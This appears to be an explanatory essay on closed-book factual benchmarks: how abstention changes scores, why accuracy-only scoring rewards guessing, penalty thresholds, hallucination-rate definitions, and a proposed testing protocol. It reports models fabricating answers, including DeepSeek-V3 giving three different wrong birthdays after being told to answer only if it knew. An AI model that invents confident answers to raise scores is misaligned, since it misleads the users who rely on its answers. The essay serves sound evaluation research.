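Declining to answer can hide far more knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 got 50.9% of the questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 19.2%, largely because Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of them. When it did answer, it was right 54.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-5's 53.8%. If it had been pushed to answer every question, it could have scored anywhere from 19.2% to 83.7%, depending on how many of the declined questions it would have got right. Its score would probably have been nearer the lower end, since a model is more likely to decline the questions it finds hardest.

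Epoch AI's best-guess instruction gives that push. It cut the share of questions that models declined from 15% on average to under 1%.

The paraphrase tests showed that a model can also fail to recall a stored fact because of the question's wording, and WikiProfile's results show that it may fail for other reasons.

Answer keys are sometimes wrong too. Haas and colleagues discarded 145 of the 1,218 questions they had left at one stage, 101 because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources and 44 because sources disagreed about a number. That is 12%, four times the share of faulty items that Wei and colleagues had estimated for the original test.

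Choosing hard questions may be part of the reason, because a question with a wrong answer key looks hard. Suppose 3% of questions have a wrong key, and a model misses all of those and half of the rest. If the tester keeps only the questions the model missed, the share with a wrong key nearly doubles, to about 6% ($0.03/(0.03+0.485)$).

### How scoring rules reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers partly to how models first learn from text. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Let $e$ be the share of a model's statements that are false, and $m$ the share of statements it would misclassify in an even mix of true and false ones. Leaving out two terms that are usually small, they prove that

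$$e\;\ge\;2m$$

A model that has never read someone's birthday can't tell the true date from a false one, so the rate $m$ at which it misjudges whether a date is correct is close to one half, and the rate $e$ at which it generates wrong dates is close to 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

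A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but an ordinary accuracy score gives that no credit. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero, and even a random guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

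They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns more than declining only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>t$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for 75%, but 2 points is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) A tester can vary the threshold and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises.

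This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much of models' guessing comes from them. Penalties also create false failures. Most people surveyed said Kate, the student who panicked and wrote "1603", knew the date, but she would probably have left the answer blank if a mistake had lost her nine points. A penalised score measures both what a model knows and how well it can tell what it knows.

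Penalties can change which model comes first. AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident. With $c$ right answers and $i$ wrong ones out of $N$ questions, its main score is

$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}$$

When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of the questions correctly but had the highest main score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models had a main score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

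Similar reversals between accuracy and net score followed. On an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its net score of 20 was below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 33. On a later version, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, by one point.

A new model's higher accuracy may not mean that it knows more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower.

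### Current scores and what they count

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

| Score | What it counts | Model and result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, accuracy | Right answers out of all questions | Gemini 3 Pro, 72.1% | December 2025 |
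| AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Right answers out of all questions | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% (highest) | Late 2026 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, net score | Right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 (highest) | Late 2026 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, hallucination rate | Wrong answers out of all questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% (lowest) | Late 2026 |

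The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, but incorrectly describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. By that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so about 40% of all its responses were wrong.

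Claude Fable 5.2's figures show why no one of these scores is enough. If it got 79% of the questions right and its net score was 67, it got about 12% wrong, and its answers to the remaining 9% were partly right or missing. It has the best net score, but it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the same answers would give it a net score of −29, which is worse than declining every question.

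A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of knowledge, since a model that declined to answer every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

### Three uses of a score

People use closed-book scores to rank models, to estimate how much a model knows, and to decide whether it knows a particular fact. The evidence is best for ranking. In the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA's original wordings and averaged 37.4% over all the wordings. Across the 13 models, the two scores differed by at most 2.4 points. Ranking the models by the average instead of the original score swaps only two pairs of neighbours, and each pair had been less than a point apart.

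Chance matters more when models have similar scores. A score of 73% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on how the score treats declined questions. Claude Opus 4 came ninth of 13 models on SimpleQA Verified by accuracy, seventh by F-score and second by the share of attempted questions it got right. A ranking by accuracy fairly predicts which model will give more right answers to similar questions under the same instructions. It's a fair ranking of knowledge only if the models guess about equally often and equally well, but models A and B don't.

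Estimating how much a model knows from its score requires two values that benchmarks don't report: $h$, the share of known facts it answers correctly, and $g$, the share of unknown facts it answers correctly. If $h$ is 95% and $g$ is 40%, a score of 73% means that the model knows 60% of the facts. If $h$ is 80% and $g$ is 10%, the same score means that it knows 90%. Agreement between accuracy on a single wording and average accuracy across wordings doesn't narrow this range, because lucky guesses can raise both. The estimate also can't be extended to facts outside the test unless the tester drew the questions at random.

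Even WikiProfile isn't a random sample of Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues began with 10,000 randomly chosen pages, but they selected facts that were hard to guess, balanced them by topic, and kept fewer than half of the 5,000 candidates that remained.

A single answer is weakest as evidence of whether a model knows a particular fact. If model A answers correctly, there is a 78% chance that it knows the fact, and if it answers wrongly, there is still an 11% chance, because 30 of its 270 wrong answers were on facts it knew.

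Rewording the question and asking again may not help much. If model A's lucky guesses were independent, two right answers would raise the chance that it knew the fact from 78% to 89%. But a model that says "Algiers" for every Algerian artist will say it however the question is worded. If lucky guesses always repeat, the chance is only 77% after two right answers. A tester needs questions that a model that knows the fact would answer differently from one that is guessing.

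### A protocol

The tester should name a domain, such as the first gigs of British bands that have a Wikipedia article, and then draw about 500 facts from it at random, regardless of difficulty. Two people should check each answer against separate sources, and the tester should keep the questions private until the models have answered them.

Each fact then gets nine questions.

| Type of question | Example | Number |
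|---|---|---|
| Direct | Where did Oasis play its first gig? | 3 wordings |
| Reversed, if it has one right answer | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | 2 wordings |
| Companion fact | On which street in Manchester was the Boardwalk club? | 1 |
| Consequence | On which street did Oasis play its first gig? | 1 |
| Second language | The direct question in French, with the band's name unchanged | 1 |
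| Guessing control | Where did an invented Manchester band play its first gig? | 1 |

The control gives an estimate of $g$. If the model often answers "the Boardwalk" for a band that never existed, it may be naming a well-known Manchester club whenever it is asked about a Manchester band.

For all nine questions, the tester should ask for a best guess and collect eight responses at temperature 1, as Calderon and colleagues did. A model passes a question if at least five of the eight are right. A model with a 90% chance of being right each time would pass 99.5% of the time, and one with a 30% chance would pass about 6%.

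To test stability, the user responds to a right direct answer by objecting without evidence in eight conversations and making a neutral remark in eight others, then asks the question again each time. To test for guessing, the tester also repeats one direct question eight times with a stated confidence threshold of 50% and eight times with 90%, using the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. These additions bring the total to 104 responses per fact, or 52,000 for 500 facts, which is less than a third of what Calderon and colleagues collected from each model in each mode. The tester should run everything once with thinking off and once with it on.

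If a model fails a question, the tester should put the source sentences in the prompt and ask again. A question that strong models still fail is probably faulty, and the tester should remove it for every model.

The results should include:

- the rule for choosing facts, the exact prompts and the date of the test;
- single-wording accuracy with its margin of error, and separate counts of wrong and declined answers at each threshold;
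- the share of facts that pass in all three direct wordings, and in both reversed ones;
- the share of consequences that the model gets right, counting only facts for which it also passes the direct and companion questions;
- the share of right answers that survive the translation, and the share that survive an objection compared with a neutral remark;
- how often the control produces the real fact's answer;
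- the correlation between each pair of tests across facts, and the share of facts that pass them all.

Someone interested in one fact can ask the same questions about that fact alone. Two or three invented bands would be a better control than one, because a single answer of "the Boardwalk" might be a coincidence.
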